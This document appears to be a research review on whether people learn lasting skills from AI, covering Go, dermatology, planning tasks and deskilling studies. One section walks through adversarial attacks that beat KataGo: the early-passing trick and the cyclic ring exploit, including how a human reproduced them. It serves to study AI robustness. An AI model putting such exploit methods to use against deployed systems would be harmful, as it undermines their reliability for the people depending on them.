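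Choi and colleagues' results for different stages point the same way. They compared players under 28 with older players, and found that the younger group had improved by 0.209 percentage points more over the first 30 moves. When they averaged over the first 180 moves, the difference shrank to 0.053. If the younger players had gained no further advantage after move 30, we would expect 0.209 × 30/180 ≈ 0.035. The figures therefore imply a small extra advantage in moves 31 to 180:

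(180 × 0.053 − 30 × 0.209) / 150 ≈ 0.02 percentage points per move

That is about a tenth of the advantage in the opening, and it may be too small to distinguish from zero.

Choi and colleagues offer two explanations for this decline. One is that the opening is the most uncertain stage, so players have the most to learn there. The other is that opening moves are repeated more often. A professional who plays 100 training games against an engine will see similar opening moves 100 times, but any particular later position only once. Memorization depends on such repetition, but a concept could be useful even if no position recurred. Players would still need enough examples to notice the concept, and similar examples are also more common in the opening.

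They also found that large errors became rarer. The number of moves that lowered the win rate by ten percentage points or more fell by 0.15 to 0.5 per game, and the worst mistake in a game became four to seven percentage points smaller. Either better understanding or memorization could explain these changes. A player who stops playing one faulty joseki avoids the same error in every game where it used to occur.

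#### A scale that changes during the game

Win rates may also hide improvement late in the game. The blogger points out that on an empty board, one engine gives White a 60% chance of winning with a bonus of 7.5 points for moving second, but only 44% with a bonus of 6.5. One point is therefore worth 16 percentage points at the start. Once one side is far ahead, a mistake of several points may hardly change the win rate, and a player whose chance of winning is already 10% can lose at most 10 more percentage points.

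The blogger uses this to argue that the index exaggerates early mistakes, but it also weakens the claim that players have stopped improving later in the game. If late mistakes barely affect the win rate, avoiding them will barely affect it either, so part of the apparent lack of progress after move 100 could come from the scale.

Counting the points that each move loses would help distinguish understanding from memory. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) does this for 200 professional games played since 2016. It counts a move as an error if it lost at least three points, and covers only the part of each game in which both sides still had a realistic chance of winning. Professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves, but made them on about 5–10% of moves between 80 and 150 and nearly 15% between 170 and 190. Most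 serious mistakes therefore occur long after the joseki are over. The paper gives no matching figures for games before 2016, so we can't tell from its data whether these late errors have become rarer.

#### Evidence from the middle of the game

They do compare earlier and later games on another measure, called *strategic tension*. It is high when the fates of many groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several of them. To estimate it, they placed an extra stone at random and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed. They assigned a strong link to areas whose forecasts tended to change together, especially if the areas were close to each other. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, a number that grows when many areas are strongly linked.

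Professional games since 2016 have had higher tension than those from 2000 to 2015, including in the middlegame. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players have learned from AI to keep more of the board unsettled, which would mean their learning extends well beyond the corners.

The evidence for this is mixed. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, although it peaked between 2016 and 2019. High tension is not in itself a sign of skill, since beginners' games have far more of it than professionals' games. A player who has memorized joseki that leave the corners unsettled will also reach the middle of the game with more tension on the board, whether or not they understand how to handle it. The result shows that professional play has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change came from understanding or memorizing.

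### An analysis that could settle the question

Researchers could test the joseki explanation directly by checking whether the local pattern around each move, rather than the whole board position, had appeared before. For a move in a corner, they might record the stones in the surrounding ten-by-ten area and treat rotations, reflections and swapped colors as the same pattern. They would look for that pattern in earlier professional games and in a large collection of joseki generated with the engines that players had at the time.

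This would sort the moves into three kinds. In some, the pattern is familiar and the usual answer is best. In others, the pattern is familiar but stones elsewhere on the board make a different answer better. These are the foils, and the choice of joseki provides many of them. In the rest, the pattern itself is new. The table shows how quality might change under each explanation, with invented figures chosen so that the total gain is the same:

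| Kind of move (all figures invented) | Share of moves | Gain from memorized joseki only | Gain from understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern, usual answer best | 70% | +0.80 | +0.54 |
| Familiar pattern, different answer best | 10% | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| New pattern | 20% | 0 | +0.51 |
| All moves | 100% | +0.54 | +0.54 |

Players who had only memorized joseki would improve where the usual answer works, get slightly worse on the foils, and play new patterns as well as they did before. Players who understood more would improve on all three. The actual results would probably fall somewhere in between, and the gains on foils and new patterns would indicate how much players had improved beyond what memory can explain.

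To avoid the problems of the earlier tests, the analysis should keep the moves that match the AI's choice, since removing them can create an apparent improvement. It should measure lost points as well as win rates, using an engine the players didn't train with. It should compare every year with a record of the same size, because a growing database would make more patterns count as familiar each year. Players will still have prepared some of the seemingly new patterns at home, so players without access to engines, such as those in the army, would again be a useful comparison.

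Much of the material already exists. Shin and colleagues have published their code and the engine's evaluations, and collections of professional games are available.

A pattern that is new in a ten-by-ten area may contain a smaller group of stones that the player has seen hundreds of times, like the chunks that Chase and Simon described in chess. Researchers could therefore repeat the analysis with smaller and smaller areas. If players improved only where a small group was familiar, they would have learned local shapes, but if they also improved where even the small groups were new, they would have learned something closer to a principle.

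## Where have people used an AI-found idea on their own?

Testing whether people have learned an idea is easier when someone can state it, which was hard to do for AlphaZero's concepts. Three other ideas are clearer: a way to beat Go engines, a tip for diagnosing skin lesions, and a strategy for planning ahead. A program supplied each idea, and people then used it without the program.

### A ring of stones that engines misjudge

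Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own neural network to predict each reply. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second version found a different weakness. It won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

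The attack program loses to amateurs, and after more than 2,300 games on the online Go server KGS, its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misevaluates one kind of group.

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. The attacker first places a few stones that look lost and lets KataGo surround them with a ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. A person who has played for a few months might see the danger. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another of its groups, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move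 before the capture.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone and does not detect when it has gone all the way round a ring. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly, and might count six or nine for a ring that has three. The ring itself does seem to cause the error. In one position, the researchers broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This did not change which groups were in danger or what the best next moves were, but it changed KataGo's evaluation dramatically.

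### The same plan in different games

One of the researchers, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, studied the attack program's games and then tried the idea without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available to play on KGS. He also beat it after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start, although a human professional given nine would almost never lose to anyone.

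Wang and colleagues describe four of his wins in detail:

| Opponent | Inner stones in place by move | Ring surrounded by move | Engine resigned by move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 positions a move | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 positions a move | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005 | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine extra stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

Pelrine could not have played these games from a memorized sequence, because the engines chose half of the moves, Leela Zero does not play like KataGo, and the nine extra stones changed the starting position. He had to recognize in each new position how far the plan had progressed and what remained to be done. Against KataGo, he reached a position by move 95 in which the engine's best move was to close the ring itself. Against Leela Zero, he turned down a safe connection at about the same stage because he needed the move to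 surround the ring. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

There was no control group, but this case hardly needs one, because even the best human players almost never beat these engines. Many players had also used KataGo since 2019 without, as far as the researchers know, anyone exploiting the weakness. Pelrine had clearly learned something, though fifteen games are too few to show exactly how reliably he could win with the method. The 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from about 68% to nearly 100%. Other people have since used the same idea to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

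The attack program worked less well against other engines. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (4%). It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so the replies kept differing from its predictions. Pelrine could see what Leela Zero played and adjust his plan.

He learned more about engines than about Go, since a human opponent would save the ring. But he knows what each step of the plan is for.

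### What the defences changed

KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness, which created a series of harder tests for anyone who had learned the idea. From December 2022, they started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attack program won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that searched only 32 positions a move. The researchers then trained the attack program further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions a move. It still captured rings, but arranged them slightly differently.

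Stronger defences did not solve the problem either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds of training against successive new attackers. They also built a Go engine on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. New attack programs beat both with rings. One that used an unusually large ring won 56% of its games against the official KataGo network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.

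Pelrine again studied the games and tried the new attacks by hand. The vision transformer was the easiest to beat. The large ring worked on his third attempt against KataGo's December 2023 network, which was searching 4,096 positions a move. Another ring attack took him more than 20 attempts against the same network, although it was searching only 512.

In the game Pelrine finally won with that attack, his last threat against the ring was also a natural move for a different purpose. Tseng and colleagues think this made the engine less likely to examine the danger to the ring. The attack program doesn't seem to use such double threats, so Pelrine had apparently added something to the idea, which is hard to explain as imitation. But the researchers also say the program may exploit something subtler that Pelrine had missed.

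Pelrine had less success with an attack that does not involve a ring, in which the engine needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. The attack program won 91% of its games this way against the December 2023 network when the network examined 512 positions per move. Pelrine could make the attack work when the engine examined one position per move, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512.

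He seems to have understood why. The engine has to search enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to calculate what follows, so the attacker must keep the rest of the board delicately balanced. The program can probably do this much more precisely than a person. An expert can therefore understand an AI's idea and still fail an unaided test of it, because using the idea takes more calculation than people can manage.

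### The skin around the lesion

Medical students learned a simpler idea. Programs trained on 10,000 images of skin lesions had become better than human experts at recognizing pigmented actinic keratoses, scaly patches caused by long exposure to the sun. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) studied how a network did this using class-activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. For pigmented actinic keratoses, the maps highlighted the skin around the patch, which is often sun-damaged. After the researchers taught medical students to look there too, the students diagnosed these lesions correctly more often.

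A class-activation map shows where the network gets its information, but not what it detects there, so people had to identify the feature as sun damage. Dermatologists already knew that the sun causes these lesions. The network's contribution was to show that the surrounding skin deserved more attention, which was apparently new to some specialists. Harald Kittler, a dermatologist at the Medical University of Vienna with more than a decade of experience, added the tip to his classes.

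Invented numbers can illustrate how much the tip helps. Suppose a patch is equally likely to be an actinic keratosis or a harmless spot, and sun damage surrounds 80% of keratoses but only 40% of harmless spots. If the surrounding skin is damaged, the probability of a keratosis rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. The tip helps much less in telling a keratosis from lentigo maligna, an early form of melanoma that also grows on sun-damaged skin.

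Lentigo maligna would therefore be a good comparison case. Students who answered "keratosis" whenever they saw damaged skin would find more of the keratoses but would also mislabel some melanomas.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to experts, because a student may gain a lot from a cue that most specialists already use without thinking. Images also don't reproduce the conditions of a clinic. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a comment on AI in skin examination, points out that such studies use lesions that somebody has already selected, cropped and confirmed. A doctor with the patient in the room sees the surrounding skin anyway, so being told to look at it may help less.

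### Planning from the end

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-controlled experiments. Players moved a spider through a web in three steps, collecting a reward or paying a penalty at each stop. The amounts were hidden, but players could pay $1 of play money to reveal any one of them. The amount was ±2 or ±4 at the first stop, ±4 or ±8 at the second, and ±24 or ±48 at the third, with all four values equally likely at each stop.

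Players do better by revealing the last stops first. Suppose a player can reveal only one amount, and then takes a path through that stop if the amount is positive and avoids it otherwise. Revealing a last stop is worth (24 + 48) / 4 = $18 on average, while revealing a first stop is worth (2 + 4) / 4 = $1.50. Each reveal costs $1.

The researchers' program worked out the best strategy for the whole game. For everything a player might know so far (*b*) and every stop the player might reveal next (*c*), it calculated the expected result of revealing that stop and then continuing as well as possible:

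Q(b, c) = E[r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′)]

Here *b′* is what the player knows afterwards, *c′* is the next choice, and *r* is the cost of looking or, once the player stops looking, the expected value of the best path. The program started from the states with nothing left to reveal and worked backwards. The strategy it found is to reveal the last stops first and, if one shows +48, to go straight there without revealing the stops on the way.

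Players did not read this rule. In ten practice rounds, one group had to wait after each poor choice of what to reveal, while the screen highlighted the stops they should have revealed. The further the choice fell below the best value of Q, the longer the wait. A second group received similar feedback on the spider's first move but none on what they revealed. A third practised without feedback. Everyone then took an unaided test with random rewards, so players could not succeed by remembering earlier answers.

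Different people took part in each experiment. The scores run from 0 for choosing paths at random to 100 for the best strategy, or a close approximation to it:

| Unaided test | Feedback on what they revealed | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Near transfer, immediately | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Near transfer, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
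| Far transfer, immediately | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the near-transfer test, players routed an aeroplane through a network of airports. The task had five steps instead of three, more varied amounts, and a higher price for looking, but the largest amounts were still at the end. The trained group led the group without feedback by about 17 points immediately and 24 points a day later. Priming should have faded by the next day, so the later lead is good evidence that people had learned something lasting.

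In the test of far transfer, people had to plan a cheap road trip that ended in any city with an airport. Under time pressure, they looked up hotel prices by typing city names into a search engine. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so checking possible destinations first again made sense. The trained group's lead over the group without feedback shrank to about 8 points, and its 3-point lead over the group with feedback on moves could easily be due to chance. The trained group looked up an airport city first in 46% of trips, compared with 39% in both of those groups.

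Even this modest result came after people were given a hint. After practising, they had to say what lesson they had learned and how they could use it to plan a road trip, so they knew the lesson was relevant, as did people given the hint in Gick and Holyoak's tumor problem. Callaway and colleagues regard the effect as an upper limit on what to expect in real life, where nobody points out the connection.

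In a further experiment, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it was no longer especially good. The researchers conclude that players had learned a specific way of planning, but not why the structure of the game made it work. Players could use the strategy with spiders and aeroplanes, but had a poor sense of its limits.

Many people also found this strategy without the program. In the first experiment, the group without feedback started with a last stop on 66% of test rounds, compared with 98% for the trained group, so the training mostly made people use a sensible idea consistently. In another game, all the stops had the same range of amounts, which made the best strategy much harder to guess. The trained group scored 77 and the group without feedback scored 59, but trained players used a strategy close to the best one only 17% of the time. Most of them had evidently learned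 something useful, but not as good as the strategy the program had found.

### Advice that stayed on the screen

A related study shows how easily a test of learning can become a test of following instructions. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues used a program to turn the same strategy into written advice. The advice for planning a road trip was to look up the most distant hotels first, and the advice for choosing a mortgage was to check the long-term interest rates first. People with the advice planned cheaper trips and picked the cheapest mortgage 81% of the time, compared with 47% for those without it.

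However, the advice stayed on the screen throughout, so people got these results with the AI's help. They also didn't have to see what hotels and interest rates have in common, because the program had already put the strategy into the terms of each task. Becker and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people understood the advice or just complied with it. They could have found out by removing the advice for the last few decisions.

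Their first experiment shows how closely people can match a strategy just by following instructions. The researchers disguised the spider game as a passcode test for entering another planet. The 21 people who received step-by-step instructions clicked on coloured circles without knowing that the numbers underneath were rewards, or that there was a path to plan. Even so, 85% of their clicks agreed with the strategy.

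### Comparing the learners

Pelrine was the only expert whose unaided performance these studies measured. The students were beginners, and the people who planned routes were volunteers recruited online. A professional route planner might well already look at the destinations first and gain nothing from the training.

The ideas also differ in how new they were. Sun damage and planning from the end were familiar, so some people would have used them anyway. In the planning experiments, random assignment shows that the feedback still made a difference. The ring attack was new to the people who found it, and it turned almost certain defeat into almost certain victory, which ordinary practice or extra motivation could not plausibly have done. It is uncertain how many other strong players could learn it from the games alone, since Pelrine helped to analyse the attack and worked with the people who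 had trained the program.

Neither Pelrine nor the spider players received their idea in words. Pelrine started from games without explanations, and the players saw only which stops they should have revealed. A description is still useful for designing test cases. Tseng and colleagues built a position on a small board in which Black was winning but the vision transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone and broke the ring, that estimate fell to 2%.

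Researchers could show pairs like this to two groups of equally strong players, one that has studied the attack games and one that has studied ordinary games by KataGo, and ask which position the engine will misplay. Skill at Go would help very little, because the two positions are almost the same for a human player. Someone who had learned only that engines neglect large groups would expect the same mistake in both.

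## How can one tell that an expert has only learned to rely on the AI?

Pelrine had to beat the engines without help, but many experts can consult an AI all day. Finding out whether such an expert has only learned to rely on the AI requires testing them both with and without it, and workplaces have little reason to test them without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use show far more about how people apply their existing skills than about whether they are forming new ones.

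### Relying well is a skill

*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the expert follows a share *f* of its right advice and rejects a share *r* of its wrong advice. On yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, the two together achieve

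joint accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r

Imagine a doctor who judges from images whether skin spots are cancerous. Working alone, the doctor is right on 70 of every 100 images, and a program is right on 80. At first the doctor often overrules the program for no good reason. Over the next year, the doctor notices that most of the program's mistakes are on blurred images and starts to overrule it mainly on those.

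| Doctor (all figures invented) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct with the program | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 | 70 |
| A year later, knowing the program's weak spot | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90 | 70 |
| A year later, if the doctor always obeys instead | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 70 |

Together, the doctor and the program have gained 18 points and now do better than either one alone, but the doctor is no better at recognizing cancer. Anyone who saw only the results with the program could easily think the doctor had improved.

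Blindly following the AI also raises the score from 72 to 80, so better joint results don't show that an expert relies on the AI appropriately, let alone that they have learned from it. Deliberately including some wrong advice would show whether the expert follows it blindly.

The doctor's skill also depends on this particular program. If a new version is right in 98% of cases and the doctor keeps the same habits, their joint accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 70% = 94.5%, which is worse than the 98% they would get by always accepting its answers. The better an AI gets, the more precisely an expert has to pick out its mistakes for overriding it to be worthwhile. Chess players are in roughly this position with Stockfish, so deferring to it is usually sensible.

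Experience in a field does not guarantee that an expert will rely on AI appropriately. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which incorrect AI advice led to more wrong diagnoses than no advice, among experienced radiologists as well as novice physicians.

### Doctors without their polyp detector

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for polyps with a camera, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

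Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648) in the three months after. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

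This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's drop could easily be due to chance. A group that starts with an unusually high rate tends to fall back even if nothing else changes.

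With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%. So they are unlike the invented doctor, whose results with the program improved. Perhaps they had become so much less attentive that the AI could not make up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower both rates.

Even if AI did cause the drop, these doctors are very unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. Performance in a removal test can therefore fall because people look less carefully, even if they know as much as before.

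*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they had given it up. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

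| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older, and older people have more polyps. After adjustment, these doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times what they had been before AI (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), so there is no clear sign of learning. The figure was 0.93 for the experienced doctors (0.76 to 1.12) and 0.69 in the Polish study. A loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different things.

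Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors no longer had the AI when they took the final measurements, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish doctors' loss may therefore be temporary, since doctors may look less carefully when they expect to have the AI's help again soon.

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better while using the AI but no better afterward, as we would expect if they had only learned to rely on it. But the AI may have helped them just as much on the first day, before they had learned anything about when to trust it. Their results with the AI would have to improve over time to show that they had learned to rely on it well.

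Two other studies suggest that doctors can learn from these systems. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI held up over three years, and that doctors who were already good at it improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors may well improve over three years without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but it evaluated only six doctors, so a couple of talented ones could make a large difference to the result.

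### Experts who kept their gains

A trial with patent lawyers provides better evidence because it assigned access to the AI at random. Autor and colleagues studied 133 lawyers at 11 firms for three months, according to the summary in The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). The lawyers drafted sections of patents and critiqued existing drafts, and raters scored the work without knowing who had used AI, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*.

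After 90 days, lawyers using AI produced work 0.38 standard deviations better than the control group's. They still led by 0.32 standard deviations when they worked without the AI, and learned reliance cannot explain that remaining lead. If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.32 puts the average lawyer who had practised with AI ahead of about 63% of the control group.

The lasting benefit went mostly to senior lawyers, who led by 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did well and more did badly than in the control group. Autor and colleagues think people may need basic expertise before they can gain lasting ability from an AI's help.

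It is less clear what the senior lawyers learned. They may have a better sense of what makes a patent claim strong, or they may have picked up wording and structures they can reuse in almost any draft. Testing them on a kind of invention they had never handled with the AI would help distinguish the two possibilities.

Yao studied programmers, comparing practice on Codeforces, an open website, with two elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The data cover 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 but do not show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users outside the elite contests gained about 18 fewer rating points (6% of the average gain) for each standard deviation increase in these signs. There was no clear relationship among contest entrants. Among those who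 had started in the AI era and reached the university contest, a larger shift towards this style of practice was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055).

Yao thinks the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, screen out people who let AI do their practice. This is plausible, but any programmer who becomes very good will also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the higher scores may have little to do with AI.

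Chess tournaments have worked as removal tests for decades. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, although players at world-champion level did not gain. The weaker players had clearly learned something they could use in games without the computer, but ratings don't show whether they had learned concepts or openings.

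### Programmers learning something new

An expert can also fail to gain a skill that ordinary practice would have taught. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, an AI company, describes them as mostly junior in its summary of the study.

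Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, though the paper reports 17%. The gap was largest for finding errors. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

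The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of almost everyone in the group and sorted them by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
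| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The whole difference between the two groups therefore comes from people who handed the coding or debugging to the AI. But they chose to work that way, and people who are less interested in a library may both delegate more and learn less.

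The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned in one sitting, not whether programmers lose skills they already have.

### Pupils and volunteers

The remaining removal studies tested school pupils or volunteers recruited online. Their results suggest how practice with AI can go wrong, but are weak evidence of how much experts would lose.

In a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Yao summarizes, access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades.

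Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also found that people did worse on their own after using AI, in sessions of about 13 minutes. People worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI that had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

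Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an AI could pass by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and at most 6 of the 191 in the AI group. A second experiment, with 585 people, based exclusions on a test given before the AI was introduced. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

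In the second AI group, 61% said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. These groups had done about equally well beforehand, but again the AI users chose for themselves how to use it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found weaker results with logic puzzles. The study had 124 people work on puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Some could give up a small part of their score to have an AI place one object correctly. Between the first and last phases, both without AI, people who never had access to it improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute. The gain was 1.66 in the group with the larger score deduction and 1.32 in the group with the smaller one. All three groups learned, and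 even the largest difference between them is only suggestive (one-sided p < 0.10). At the end, the smaller-deduction group was just as accurate as the group without AI but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle.

Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time reasoning before asking for help improved more. How often they asked made no clear difference once the analysis took this into account.

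*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* gives a reason not to judge learning from assisted scores. Volunteers who were not skilled at the board game Othello finished one game with an AI coach and then two similar ones alone. Among the 97 who completed every game, those who did better with the coach tended to do worse without it. The correlation was weak (−0.307), accounting for only about 9% of the variation.

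One player's first message to the coach was "where?!", followed by "now?" four times. The conversation lasted 68 seconds. The player won that game with 33 of the 64 discs but averaged 24 in the games without the coach. Another player, who called the coach "not helpful", asked whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones. That player lost the first game with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone.

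On average, the coaching had no measurable effect on how well people played, so the negative correlation does not mean that the coach made them worse. In the last two games, the coached players held an average of 0.25 more discs than a separate group of 100 people who played all three games without AI, a difference well within chance. Coached players who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more discs than the group without AI, but they may have been more attentive from the start.

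### When practice with AI helps

In preregistered experiments on writing cover letters, people who practised with an AI tool later wrote better letters without it. Practising with the tool helped more than looking up examples and tips online or getting personal feedback from experienced human editors. People who only looked at an AI-revised letter, without practising further, improved as much as those who practised with the tool, even though they worked less.

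This is a problem for the idea that people learn only if they struggle. A better explanation may be that some AI answers teach more than others. The answer "17/24" is useless for the next fraction problem, but a good cover letter shows most of what its reader is trying to learn. Seeing a chess engine's move is more like getting the fraction, and playing through its variations is more like reading the letter. The writers may still have copied a format without understanding why it works. Having them write a letter for a very unusual job would help test this.

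In a randomized trial, Reyes found that students who had used AI wrote essays with better style and relevance a week later, when they worked without it. The gains were larger among students who had used the AI to explain concepts. Students who had used it to generate text wrote better only while they had access to it. Having AI let students spend less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information, which taught them more.

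The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a trial in which law students who used AI early in a series of tasks did better later, even without it. But the website Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also used AI, as a final editor. The trial is therefore better evidence about when to use AI than about whether to use it.

Yao cites research on a call centre by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during unexpected outages than they had before they got the assistant.

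The outcome seems to depend largely on whether people still do the part of the work that builds the skill. The school experiment is the strongest evidence for this because the researchers decided which pupils got answers and which got hints, whereas in most of the other studies people chose how to use the AI. Wu and colleagues mention a similar finding from chess, where the effect of an AI's help depends on whether it prescribes a move or directs the player's attention to something.

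Prior knowledge also matters, as the patent lawyers suggest. A senior lawyer can see why an AI's draft is better and where it is wrong, but a junior lawyer may be able to tell only that it is complete.

### What taking the AI away cannot show

When people do worse than a control group after losing access to an AI, the cause may be missed practice rather than lost skill. In the fraction experiments, the control group had just solved a dozen problems unaided, which may have improved their performance, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. A third group without any practice, as in Trattner's protocol, would show whether the AI group had got worse or had only missed the gains from practice.

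Lower effort can also look like lower ability. In the first fraction experiment, the AI group skipped more problems, and nobody earned anything extra for correct answers. The AI group solved about 71% of the problems it tried (57 / 80) and the control group about 83% (74 / 89), so leaving out skipped problems narrows the gap from 17 points to 12. Paying for correct answers would show how much of the remaining gap also came from effort. An expert may also do worse for a while because a familiar routine has changed, as a driver might after losing a reversing camera, so researchers should repeat the test after the expert has worked without the AI for a few days.

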